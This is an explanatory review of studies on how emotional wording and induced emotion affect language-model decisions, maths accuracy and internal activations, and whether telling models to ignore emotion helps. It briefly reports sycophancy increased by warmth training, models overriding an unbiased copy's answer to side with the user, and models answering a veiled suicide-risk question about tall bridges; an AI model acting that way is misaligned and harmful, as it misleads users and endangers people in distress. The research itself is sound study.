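An agent makes many decisions in a row, and a slight bias in the early ones could affect all the later ones. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for such a bias with the Iowa Gambling Task, which psychologists developed to study people with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 and repeatedly draws from four decks of cards. Decks A and B pay $100 per draw, and C and D pay $50. The player has to learn from experience that the penalties in A and B are large enough to make them bad choices in the long run. Penalties are frequent but smaller in A and C, and rare but severe in B and D.

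The score for any stretch of the game is the number of draws from the good decks (C and D) minus the number from the bad ones (A and B). An agent that makes 13 good draws and 7 bad ones over 20 rounds scores 6.

To induce an emotion, the researchers asked the model to describe, in about 100 words, an imagined scene that would make it feel that emotion strongly, without naming the emotion. In one scene for anger, a friend loses a job after months of hard work and the employer responds with sarcasm. They then started a new conversation, inserted the scene as the model's own answer to a question about how it was feeling, and began the game. Three people who read 80 of the scenes identified the intended emotion 95% of the time on average. This confirms that the text conveyed the emotion, but not that the model was in any lasting emotional state while it played.

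The main comparison, between anger and no induced emotion, covered four models and three agent designs, with 18 matched games per condition. The simplest, the Query agent, sees a list of past results before each choice. The ReAct agent also writes out brief reasoning, and the Reflexion agent keeps a short memory of lessons. Ho and colleagues compared three scores and the profit for each of the twelve combinations of model and agent. Only two of the 48 comparisons were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. They conclude that induced emotion has no significant effect on average. In an earlier human study, by contrast, happy players improved faster at the start than sad ones.

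However, their figures do not rule out a modest effect. The angry agent made less profit in ten of the twelve combinations, including all nine that used the three smaller models. These results are not independent, since the same models and payoff schedules recur across combinations, but their direction is consistent. Profits also varied widely from game to game, so 18 games could easily be too few to detect a moderate loss.

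Anger had clearer effects in particular settings, including how agents responded to penalties. When a Reflexion agent running on GPT-OSS-20B had chosen badly in the first 20 rounds, it tended to recover in the next 20 if no emotion had been induced, but was more likely to persist with its poor choices if anger had been induced. Qwen3-4B showed this pattern weakly, and Llama 3.1-8B carried over its early tendencies only slightly in either condition.

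The other effect was on exploration, which Ho and colleagues measured by the number of different decks the agent tried in the first ten rounds. Anger reduced it by about 0.85 standard deviations in Query agents running on the two Qwen models. The researchers also recorded when an agent first chose the same deck three times in a row. Anger brought this forward by about eleven rounds in the Query agent on Qwen2.5-7B (p = 0.0003), and the result remained significant after correction for testing twelve combinations. But anger delayed the first run of three in the Query agent on GPT-OSS-20B. Exploring less did not reliably lead to worse scores later.

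### Why the results differ

Emotional context usually affects smaller models more. In Saim and Jiang's experiment, moral ratings shifted most in the two models with 8 billion parameters and barely changed in GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Size does not fully explain the differences, because GPT-OSS-20B reversed the order of reasonable and unreasonable claims at least four times as often as Qwen3-30B. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer open models were more sensitive to context than their predecessors, while newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive.

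Training can make a model more sensitive to emotion. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models to reply in a warmer style and compared them with the originals on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the difference grew to 11.9 points, but anger and happiness did not change it significantly. An agent trained to be comforting may therefore have a larger effect to remove, and a test with only angry users might miss it.

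Some questions leave little room for emotion to influence the answer. The figures in an arithmetic problem determine the result, but whether a parent's decision deserves a 3 or a 4 for acceptability is a matter of judgement. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested both clear and ambiguous cases. They gave eight models loan applications, medical triage cases and grade appeals with explicit rules, and added emotional stories to some of them. The stories changed approval rates by an average of −0.1 percentage points. In a grade appeal that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", the change was +8.2 points. The uncertainty range included zero, but the increase is consistent with emotion having more influence where a rule leaves room for judgement.

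Results also depend on whose emotion it is. In Zhao and colleagues' prompts, the emotion belongs to the user, and the model can treat it as somebody else's. Giving the emotion to the model's own role can have a much stronger effect. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, prompted Qwen3-4B to simulate an emotion and then offered it gambles, such as a choice between a certain $5 and a 10% chance of $100. The gamble is worth 0.1 × 100 = $10 on average, and without an assigned emotion the model chose almost entirely by this kind of calculation. With fear it hardly ever gambled, and with anger it sometimes gambled even when the certain amount was worth more. (Steering towards the emotions instead produced smaller and less reliable shifts.)

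Assigning fear to a model works much like instructing it to act frightened. In Tak and colleagues' illustrative example, the model's reasoning favors gambling, but the model declines because the user wants it to show fear. This may explain why they found much larger effects than Ho and colleagues, who also gave the emotion to the model's role but never named it or asked the model to act on it. An instruction to ignore emotion would tell the model to disregard part of the input when the user is frightened, but it would contradict another instruction when the model's role is frightened.

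### When distress should change the answer

All of this assumes that an answer ought to stay the same when the emotion changes, which is true only if the emotion is irrelevant to the task. Chun and Elkins express this requirement as an equation:

M(x, n₀) = M(x, n₁)

Here x is the facts of the case, n₀ and n₁ are two different accompanying stories, and M is the model's distribution of decisions. Given the same facts, the model should be equally likely to approve the application whichever story it reads. The equation is a sensible standard only if neither story contains facts that should affect the decision.

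In one loan case, an applicant with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage, but the rules require at least 680. One version of the application adds a vivid account of insecure housing and personal danger, and another adds a passage of similar length about something unrelated, such as a botanical garden. Neither changes the score, so the model should refuse both. If the score rises to 700, it should approve. The stories had little effect on the models' decisions, but the models still responded to relevant facts. In the financial and medical cases, they changed their decision correctly in at least 97% of trials when the decisive fact changed. The prompts in the main experiment told the models to set the stories aside, but removing that instruction made little difference.

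The distress shouldn't affect the loan decision, but it can reasonably affect how tactfully the model explains a refusal, or whether it mentions other sources of help.

In other cases, a user's distress should change the answer itself. One of the test messages in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025) comes from a user who has just lost their job and asks which bridges in New York are taller than 25 metres. Straight after news of a job loss, this otherwise ordinary question may indicate suicidal thoughts. An appropriate reply would respond to the possible danger and encourage the user to get immediate support, without naming any bridges. Models tested on messages like this did significantly worse than 16 human therapists, and larger models were no better overall.

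A system prompt telling the model to ignore emotional context and answer only the question would make the harmful reply more likely. The bridge message contains no angry or tearful wording that a model could safely discard. The model has to infer the distress from the job loss and the question together, just as it has to infer the danger in the cheerful message about Tylenol. In the equation, the job loss belongs in x.

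Many real messages mix emotional content with facts that are relevant to the decision. Chun and Elkins wrote hardship stories that had no bearing on the decision, but they point out that a real applicant's story may contain evidence of financial instability. Suppose an applicant with a credit score of 700 writes in despair that they lost their job last week. A lender whose rules consider income should ignore the despair but needs to know about the job loss. A model that followed an instruction to ignore the whole story would approve the loan based on a salary the applicant no longer earns.

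## What happens to answers when a model is told to ignore emotional language

Maths problems avoid the difficulty with the loan application, because it is easy to check that their emotional wording contains no relevant facts. Dokme and colleagues used such problems in what is probably the most direct published test of telling a model to ignore emotion. They rewrote problems in an emotional tone and measured how much accuracy fell, with and without a system prompt telling the model to disregard the emotion.

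### How 900 problems became 5,400

The researchers took 400 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 300 easier arithmetic problems from MultiArith and 200 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. They produced six emotional versions of each, one each for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, giving 5,400 in total.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B to rewrite the problems, using about 126,000 examples written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. Roughly half of the examples turned neutral text emotional, and the rest did the reverse. They trained five variants of the model, so they had several candidate rewrites for each problem. From those that preserved the mathematics, they kept the one whose wording differed most from the original.

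Software rejected any rewrite that lost a number or a word such as "each" or "half". Claude Haiku 4.5 then looked for subtler changes of meaning, and people reviewed whatever it flagged. One sad rewrite was rejected because it emptied the boxes of marbles that the reader was supposed to count. An audit of 2,400 rewritten GSM8K problems found three doubtful cases, far too few to explain a loss of several percentage points.

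Eighteen models answered the original and emotional versions. These are the average losses in percentage points, calculated from the published scores, when the prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning:

| Models | GSM8K | MultiArith | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 billion parameters (four models) | 6.8 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| 7–9 billion (four models) | 5.4 | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| 24–72 billion (four models) | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
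| Frontier models (six models) | 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the average GSM8K loss of the twelve smaller models only a little, from 5.1 to 4.2 points. The headline range of 2 to 10 points overstates the loss for the strongest models. GPT-5.4 lost 1.2 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on the science questions.

Disgust caused the largest average loss, at 6.4 points, followed by fear (5.2) and sadness (4.1). Anger, the emotion of the student asking about the final exam, caused a loss of 2.6 points. Surprise (2.4) and joy (1.9) also caused losses, so the harm is not limited to negative emotions.

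In one GSM8K problem, Elvis drives west from his house for 5 hours, then turns around and drives east for 8 hours, all at 18 miles per hour. He ends up 8 × 18 − 5 × 18 = 54 miles from his house. Qwen-2.5-3B answered 54 for the original, a neutral rewording and a longer unemotional paraphrase. In the disgusted version, Elvis has to "slobber his way back east for another revolting 8 hours". This version kept every number and direction, but the model added the two distances instead of subtracting and answered 13 × 18 = 234.

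### Whether emotion causes the loss

Emotional rewrites tend to be longer than the originals, so Dokme and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 pad each problem with bland words such as "standard" and "routine" until it was about as long as the emotional versions. Accuracy changed by about one point on average across the eighteen models, in no consistent direction.

On GSM8K, the four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters were an exception to that average. The padded paraphrases lowered their accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.0 points for emotion, so some of their loss on mathematics probably comes from the rewriting itself. The gap was much wider on the science questions, where the paraphrases lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and emotion lowered it by 4.8.

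The researchers tested three other styles on two small models. Archaic, Shakespearean wording did not lower scores. Neither did bureaucratic wording, although a judge model rated it the least plausible of all the styles as something a person would type. The third style, which described decay and grime in a flat voice without emotion words, lowered scores by about 3.5 points, slightly more than the emotional versions did.

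Dokme and colleagues conclude that emotionally loaded content, rather than unusual style, makes the answers worse. The result for grime fits this, but it also fits the simpler explanation that any vivid detail interferes with the model's use of the figures. None of the controls added vivid but emotionally neutral detail, such as a close description of Elvis's dashboard. Which explanation is right matters because an instruction to ignore emotional language gives a model no obvious reason to ignore a flat description of dirt.

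Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 1,866 errors that four small models made only on the emotional versions. In 30% of them, the emotional wording seemed to have distracted the model from a key quantity. The same pattern appeared in 14% of errors on the padded paraphrases and 4.5% of errors on the original problems. The researchers call this "attention competition", but the label describes mistakes in the models' written reasoning, and they did not measure attention inside the models.

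### Telling the model to ignore it

To test this directly, the researchers gave eight of the models a system prompt telling them to focus only on the maths problem and to "ignore any emotional, dramatic, or non-functional language, and solve the underlying problem."

They compared this with *neutralisation*, which means rewriting the emotional text in a neutral tone before the model answers it. The Llama-based rewriter did this without seeing the original problem. If O, E and N are a model's accuracy on the original, emotional and neutralised versions, the share of the loss that neutralisation recovers is

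R = (N − E) / (O − E)

A model that scores 90% on the originals, 86% on the emotional versions and 89% on the neutralised ones has recovered 3/4, or 75%. R exceeds 100% if the model does better on the neutralised versions than on the originals. The results, with step-by-step reasoning throughout, were as follows:

| Model | Loss without instruction (points) | Loss with instruction (points) | Change in loss | Share recovered by neutralisation |
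|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.30 | 0.09 | −2.21 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.24 | 3.70 | −0.54 | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.04 | 2.07 | +0.03 | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.94 | 2.52 | +0.58 | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.17 | 3.41 | +1.24 | 83% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.02 | 3.35 | +1.33 | 125% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.78 | 4.56 | +1.78 | 109% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 2.44 | 4.87 | +2.43 | 86% |

The instruction reduced the loss in two models, left it unchanged in DeepSeek-V3 and increased it in five. The average loss rose from 2.5 to 3.1 points. In Mistral-Small-24B the loss almost disappeared, a better result than neutralisation, which would have left a loss of about 0.7 points.

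The instruction may not have made five models worse, because the losses in the table's first column are mostly smaller than the main results imply for the same models and the same kind of prompt. Averaged over all 900 problems, the main results give losses of about 4.4 points for Qwen-2.5-3B and 3.8 for Qwen-2.5-7B, while the table gives 2.44 and 2.17. The reason for this discrepancy is unclear. If the main results are used for the losses without the instruction, the average loss is almost the same without it (3.2 points) as with it (3.1), although Mistral-Small-24B still improves a great deal with the instruction.

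Some of the changes are also small enough to be noise. Dokme and colleagues give no margin of error for them, but their 95% interval for Llama-3.1-8B's loss on GSM8K alone runs from 2.2 to 8.0 points. The instruction seems to have been unreliable, because it worked very well in one model and gave no consistent benefit in the others. The researchers did not try it on the strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5.4 and o3.

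Neutralisation was more dependable than the instruction, as one would expect, because once the rewriter has removed "revolting", no later token can retrieve that word through attention. An instruction leaves the word in place and relies on the model to ignore it.

Dokme and colleagues also report that neutralisation fixed 70% of the cases in which a model solved the original problem but failed the emotional version. That figure overstates the benefit, since almost any rewording would fix some of those failures. The percentages in the table are a better measure because they also count the problems that neutralisation broke.

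Neutralisation also has drawbacks. The rewriter changed the meaning of 2% to 3% of the problems. The researchers also trained it on the same kind of artificial emotional text that it had to neutralise, so it might do worse on messages from real users. When they built the rewriter from Mistral-7B instead of Llama, some models scored lower on its neutralised problems than on the emotional ones. A rewriter that removed every sign of distress would do harm wherever distress should change the answer, as in the message about bridges.

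Removing a person's race or gender from a case also works better than asking a model to disregard it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models, like people, cannot simulate the decision they would have made without knowing such facts. But a model can send the case without those facts to a fresh copy of itself and get the copy's decision. This reduced both bias and sycophancy, although models sometimes overrode the copy's answer in favour of the user.

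### Why an instruction might not help

The instruction may change how well a model does on the original, unemotional problems as well as the emotional ones. Either change would affect the loss, which is accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the emotional versions (O − E). Qwen-2.5-3B's loss grew by 2.4 points, which could mean that the model got worse at emotional problems or better at the originals. Mistral-Small-24B's loss could have vanished because the model disregarded the emotion, or because the instruction made it worse at the originals too. Dokme and colleagues report only the losses under the instruction, not the two accuracies, so we cannot tell which explanation is right.

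They also did not test a system prompt that didn't mention emotion, and their other runs had no system prompt. Any added text might have some effect. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that irrelevant or even random text before a question slightly lowered the score most of the tested models gave to the correct answer. The wording of the instruction may also have caused trouble, because it refers to a maths problem but 200 of the 900 problems are science questions.

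The instruction might instead act as a second task that competes with the first. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, using constraints that should not have made the problems harder. For each problem a model had already solved, they identified features of its successful answer, such as its length, its method or a word it contained. They then gave the model the problem again and required an answer with five of those features.

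Under these constraints, Llama-3.1-8B solved 87.2% of the maths problems it had previously solved, Qwen-2.5-7B solved 86.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 96.7%. Telling the models to put the correct solution ahead of the constraints did not reliably improve the results. Merely paraphrasing the problems to the same length produced about half of the loss in the two small models, so the constraints themselves account for only 5 or 6 percentage points.

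This makes it plausible that an instruction to ignore emotion can lower accuracy, but it does not fully explain the results for emotional text. If following the instruction lowered accuracy by c points on both versions of a problem, the loss would stay the same, because (O − c) − (E − c) = O − E. The loss would grow only if the instruction were harder to follow when there is emotion to filter out. That is possible, since the instruction requires almost no work on a calm problem. But the added constraints hurt Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B about equally, whereas in the table above the instruction to ignore emotion helped Llama and hurt Qwen.

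The instruction may also draw attention to the emotion by naming it, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Two attention studies are relevant, though neither tests this directly. Qi and colleagues found that when models went on to fail, they attended more to the text of the constraints, especially towards the end of the answer. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave a small reasoning model simple arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant figures and found that it attended far more to the padding when it answered wrongly.

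In both studies, the extra attention could be a result of failure rather than its cause, since a model that is having difficulty may attend more to the whole prompt. Neither study compared attention to the distracting text with and without an instruction to ignore it. A simple behavioural test would be to shorten the system prompt to "focus only on the problem". If the shorter prompt worked better, the mention of emotion in the longer one would be the likely cause of the difference.

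### Instructions to ignore other irrelevant text

The idea of telling a model to ignore part of a problem goes back to Shi, Chen and colleagues' *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023). They added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 easy maths problems, in many variations. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, and the question is how much she spends in a year (6 × $8 = $48). When the problem also mentioned that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months, the model answered $96 with one prompting method and $960 with another.

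The irrelevant sentences lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex model, using step-by-step reasoning, from 95.0% to 72.4%. Adding "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" raised it to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. Sampling twenty answers and taking the most common one gave a higher accuracy of 88.1%.

Shi and colleagues ran both of the checks missing from the test on emotional text. A neutral instruction, "Solve grade school math problems", made no significant difference by itself, so the improvement came from the permission to ignore things. The full instruction barely changed accuracy on ordinary problems (60.3% without it and 58.8% with it). The instruction therefore had a real but modest effect on models that are now very old.

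The form of the distraction may explain why their instruction helped more consistently. The neighbour's shampoo is in a separate sentence, which a model can skip without losing anything it needs. In "another revolting 8 hours", the emotional word sits between two words that the model needs. This would also fit the very small effect Zhao and colleagues found when they put a separate emotional sentence before an unchanged maths problem. Dokme and colleagues' rewrites, which spread the emotion through the problem, reduced accuracy more, though the two studies mostly used different models. None of these studies used the same instruction with both kinds of text, so the explanation is untested.

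More recent models still have trouble with irrelevant text. Lee and colleagues put unrelated material before questions from eleven tests of reasoning, retrieval, tool use and alignment. An unrelated chat lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 62.5. Adding a chat is closer to an agent's situation than adding a single odd sentence, because an agent's context often contains a long, partly irrelevant conversation.

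One attempt to reduce the damage from distracting text used a prompting method designed to help a model find and use the relevant parts of a long text. After an unrelated chat, the method lowered the average scores of all three open models tested, by between 2% and 27%. It did better against misleading text written to resemble the question, and more than doubled one model's score, though only from 6.3 to 14.4. The method is more elaborate than an instruction to ignore something, so these results are indirect evidence about such instructions. Training that rewarded a model for identifying the useful information as well as for answering correctly helped more. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) also found that further training made models more resistant to distraction.

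Numbers can bias a model's judgement much as emotion can. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), eight models graded answers after seeing random scores presented as results from an earlier evaluation. Seven of the models gave lower grades because of the scores. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1, a warning reduced the estimated effect on accuracy to zero, with a margin of error of about five points in either direction. The study recommends leaving out the earlier scores wherever possible, which is the equivalent of neutralisation.

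Other results on instructions are mostly discouraging. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites work by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models still drifted towards a suggested number after being told to ignore it. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) tested several remedies for the same bias and found that none removed it, though reasoning before answering helped most. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a study by Liu and Gao in which code-auditing models missed more problems after reading false assurances that the code was safe, and instructions did not reliably restore their performance.

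Sometimes a model shows no emotional bias for an instruction to remove. In *Judge AI* (2026), language models decided an experimental legal case and disregarded sympathy for the defendant, which had no legal relevance but does sway human judges. Chun and Elkins's hardship stories likewise had little effect, with or without an instruction to set them aside. A calm, correct decision from an agent with such an instruction is therefore weak evidence that the instruction did anything. Testing its effect requires running the same agent on the same case without the instruction.

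### What the activations show

Dokme and colleagues also looked inside four of the models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They ran each version of each problem through the model and averaged the final layer's activations over all tokens, which gives one vector per version. They then measured how far each rewritten version was from its original by the cosine distance

d = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

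Here a and b are the two vectors. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

The average distance from the originals was 0.22 for emotional versions, 0.07 for neutralised versions and 0.04 for padded paraphrases. The researchers describe the emotional shift as three to four times larger than in the controls, but in their detailed figures it is about three times the shift for neutralised text and about six times the shift for paraphrases. A linear probe distinguished emotional versions from all the others with 99.9% accuracy.

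The size of the shift does not fully explain the errors. Disgust and fear, the two most harmful emotions, produced the largest shifts (both 0.26), but this pattern did not hold for the other emotions. Joy shifted the activations more than sadness did (0.21 against 0.19), yet sadness reduced accuracy by twice as much.

Much of the distance may reflect vocabulary. An average over all tokens includes the activations at words like "revolting", which the original does not contain, and a probe could separate the versions by detecting such words. The researchers did not measure activations for the archaic and bureaucratic versions, which would have been a good check because their wording is just as unusual and they did no harm. If archaic text moved the activations as far as disgust did, the distance would be weak evidence of an effect of emotion.

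More importantly, they never measured activations under the instruction to ignore emotion. Their evidence shows how emotional text affects activations and how the instruction affects answers, but not how the instruction affects activations. The four models whose activations they measured did not include Mistral-Small-24B, the model in which the instruction worked best. Its loss fell to 0.09 points, which could have happened even if its representation of the emotion stayed fully intact.

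## Where an instruction can act inside the model and how to detect it

When told to ignore emotion, Mistral-Small-24B may have encoded "revolting" more weakly, given the word less attention, or processed it as usual but kept it out of the arithmetic. All three would produce the same score. Distinguishing them requires measurements inside the model, although the position of the instruction in the prompt sometimes rules one out in advance.

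### Before or after the emotional text

With causal attention, a token never receives information from later text. If a line telling the model to ignore the tone comes after the student's complaint, it cannot change the activations for "jerk" and "garbage", only how later tokens use them. If the instruction comes first, as in a system prompt, every token of the complaint can attend to it, and the model may encode the insults differently from the start.

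The order of a prompt can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, but 54.5% when it came after them, hardly better than with no passage. In the passage-last order, the models encoded the options before processing the passage and could not update that encoding afterward. When Ok and Lee blocked the options from attending to the passage in the passage-first order, accuracy fell to 42.5%. Copying the options' activations from the passage-first order into the passage-last order raised accuracy in the latter by 6 points.

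Repeating the options after the passage also improved results by 8 points, because the second copy could attend to the passage. The 2025 paper *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* reports that giving the whole prompt twice improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened none. If the instruction has to come after the user's message, an agent's developer could similarly repeat the message after the instruction. However, the first copy would stay in the cache, so the model would have two copies of the angry complaint to ignore.

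The order of a prompt can change the method a model uses. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B tasks such as picking the fruit from a list. When the question came after the list, 79 attention heads, less than 2% of the total, formed a query at the end of the prompt meaning roughly "is this a fruit?" and attended to the item that matched. When the researchers copied this query into a run with a different list and a question about vehicles, the model chose the fruit in 86% of cases. Disabling these heads cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while disabling 79 random heads had almost no effect.

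When the question came before the list, copying the query had almost no effect. The model mostly judged each item as it read it and stored the result as a kind of flag in the item's own activations. The researchers confirmed this by planting the flag on an item that satisfied neither of the questions involved, and the model chose that item. (Researchers have proposed a similar tag to explain how models follow instructions to think about a concept.)

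An instruction in a system prompt might likewise flag "revolting" as irrelevant while the model reads it, whereas an instruction that comes after the word would have to direct attention away from it. The analogy is loose because choosing a fruit from a list is easier than separating tone from content, and the same heads were almost useless for finding a word that rhymes.

### Four ways to weaken the same effect

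A small example with invented numbers shows why a better answer reveals so little about the inside of the model. Suppose a probe reads an anger value of 2.0 at the insults in the student's complaint. The position where the model works out the grade gives those tokens an attention weight of 0.30, so 2.0 × 0.30 = 0.60 of the anger arrives there. Later layers turn this into a push towards a wrong answer with a gain of 0.5:

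effect = 2.0 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.30

An instruction could cut the effect to 0.06 by changing any one of the three numbers, or by leaving them all alone and adding a signal of −0.24 that cancels most of the push:

| What the instruction changes | Probe at the insults | Probe at the answer position | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Encoding falls from 2.0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
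| Attention falls from 0.30 to 0.06 | 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Gain falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Opposing signal of −0.24 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

A probe at the insults detects only the weaker encoding. A probe at the answer position also detects the drop in attention. But if the instruction lowers the gain or adds an opposing signal, both probes give the same readings as they would without the instruction, even though the effect has shrunk by four fifths. A researcher with only these readings would wrongly conclude that the instruction had done nothing. An instruction placed after the complaint cannot weaken the encoding, but it could still cause the other three changes.

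To distinguish a lower gain from an opposing signal, the researcher has to intervene, for example by setting the anger representation at the answer position to zero and rerunning the later layers. If the instruction lowered the gain, the effect goes from 0.06 to 0. If it added an opposing signal, the effect becomes −0.24 because that signal has nothing left to cancel.

The two mechanisms would have different effects on a milder complaint with an anger value of 1.0. With a fixed opposing signal, the effect would be 0.15 − 0.24 = −0.09, so the model would overcorrect, much as Schwarz describes in people who adjust a judgement by guesswork. With a lower gain, the effect would be a harmless 0.03.

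The intervention gives such a clear result only because the opposing signal in the example is fixed. If the model computed the signal from the anger at the answer position, as −0.4 × 0.60, setting the anger to zero would also remove the signal, and the result would look the same as a lower gain. The researcher would then have to find and disable the component that produces the signal. A real model also has many attention heads and layers, and an instruction could change several of these quantities at once.

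### Comparing four conditions

An obvious experiment is to read an anger probe on the complaint with and without the instruction. This is not enough, because the instruction might shift the probe on any text, angry or calm. The researcher also needs a neutral version of the complaint, which makes four conditions. If e and n are the readings on the emotional and neutral versions without the instruction, and e′ and n′ are the readings with it, the quantity of interest is a difference of differences:

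D = (e′ − n′) − (e − n)

Suppose the readings are e = 2.0 and n = 0.2 without the instruction, and e′ = 2.1 and n′ = 1.1 with it. The gap between the two versions falls from 1.8 to 1.0, so D = −0.8, and the model distinguishes them less sharply along this direction. A researcher who looked only at the emotional version would miss this and conclude that the instruction slightly increased the anger.

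The same calculation applies to answers. Dokme and colleagues report a change in loss for each model, which is already a difference of differences in accuracy. Researchers should report all four numbers used to calculate D, because D alone does not show which of them changed.

Dokme and colleagues have already collected half of the material for such an experiment. They recorded 12,600 activation vectors per model without the instruction, and their probe confused the neutralised versions with the originals more than any other pair. Someone could run the same texts again with the instruction. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) uses this kind of design to study robot-control models. It gives a model 256 scenes and changes only the instruction, so any change in how the model represents a scene must come from the language.

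Readings are best taken at positions that the emotional and neutral versions of the prompt share. In the problem about Elvis, these include "8 hours", the final question and the answer position, but not "revolting", which has no counterpart in the neutral version. Averaging over the whole prompt would mix these positions with the insults and the instruction itself. Placing the instruction after the text also provides a way to check the code. The instruction cannot affect earlier activations, so D must be zero at every token before it, apart from rounding errors. Any other result means there is a mistake in the code.

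### What else can move a probe

An instruction to ignore emotion has to mention emotion, which can activate the direction the researcher is trying to measure. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, came across a striking case of this. They represented an instruction as a vector by running many requests with and without it and averaging the difference in activations at the last token of the prompt:

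v = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ⁺ is the activation for request i with the instruction, xᵢ is the activation without it, and N is the number of requests. For instructions not to use a certain word, the resulting vectors made that word more likely, so Stolfo and colleagues had to compute a vector for including the word and subtract it. A vector for "ignore any emotional language" could also point towards emotion, even in a model that follows the instruction well. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models represent a concept more strongly than at baseline when told not to think about it.

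Any added text can also shift activations, whatever its topic. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) measured this effect on emotion probes. They trained probes for four states, including sad versus happy, in eight models, and followed them through 100 ten-turn conversations per model. At each turn they asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, then compared the probe's reading at the start of that answer with its reading at the start of the model's next ordinary reply. The question about feelings moved the probe by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, the same amount as a question about the length of the previous response.

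A difference of differences removes this kind of shift if the shift is equal for emotional and neutral text, but Martorell and Bianchi's results suggest that it may not be. The probe readings correlated at 0.50 between consecutive ordinary replies, but at only 0.12 or 0.15 when either question came in between. Even after the question about length, most of what had distinguished one conversation from another in the probe readings was gone. So if an instruction placed after the complaint narrowed the gap between the angry and neutral versions, any other sentence in that position might have done the same.

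The remedy is a control instruction of the same length but unrelated to emotion, such as telling the model to ignore spelling mistakes. A second control could mention emotion without asking the model to ignore it, for example by saying that some problems contain emotional language. If the instruction to ignore emotion lowers D and neither control does, the request to ignore emotion is the likely cause.

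Martorell and Bianchi also checked their probes in a way that kept the instruction's wording out of the measurement. They told a model to respond in the happiest way possible, then removed the instruction from the context before reading the probe on the response. The readings rose as expected. This works for checking a probe, but it would be a poor test of an instruction to ignore emotion. With the instruction gone, the activations depend on the complaint and the words of the reply, so the researcher would mostly be measuring expression.

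### Testing whether the emotion still drives the answer

If an anger probe gives the same reading with and without the instruction, but the answers improve, the model still represents the anger. The probe can't show whether the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the distinction between representing information and using it as basic to studying both brains and neural networks. In human vision, for instance, researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person classifies the object.

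The natural test is to swap the emotional part of the activations between runs. The researcher runs the emotional and neutral versions of a problem under the same instruction, then replaces the emotional run's component along the emotion vector with the neutral run's component:

h′ = hₑ + (v · hₙ − v · hₑ)v

Here hₑ and hₙ are the activations in the emotional and neutral runs at matching tokens, and v is the emotion vector scaled to length 1. The swap changes only the component along v. If it moves the answer towards the model's answer to the neutral version, the emotion was still affecting the answer. The reverse swap, from the emotional run into the neutral one, should make a good answer worse.

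The researcher should do this without the instruction first. If removing the emotional component undoes none of the harm in that case, the vector does not carry the effect, and the test cannot show what the instruction changed. That could easily happen, since Sofroniew and colleagues found that a model represents a user's anger along a different direction when the assistant is speaking. If the swap does help, comparing the size of the change with and without the instruction distinguishes the cases in the toy example. Without the instruction, swapping at the answer position changes the effect by 0.30. With the instruction, it changes the effect by 0.06 if the gain has fallen, and by 0.30 if there is a fixed opposing signal.

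Emotional wording lowers most models' accuracy by only a few points, so it will rarely change the answer to any given problem. The probability the model assigns to the correct answer is a more sensitive measure.

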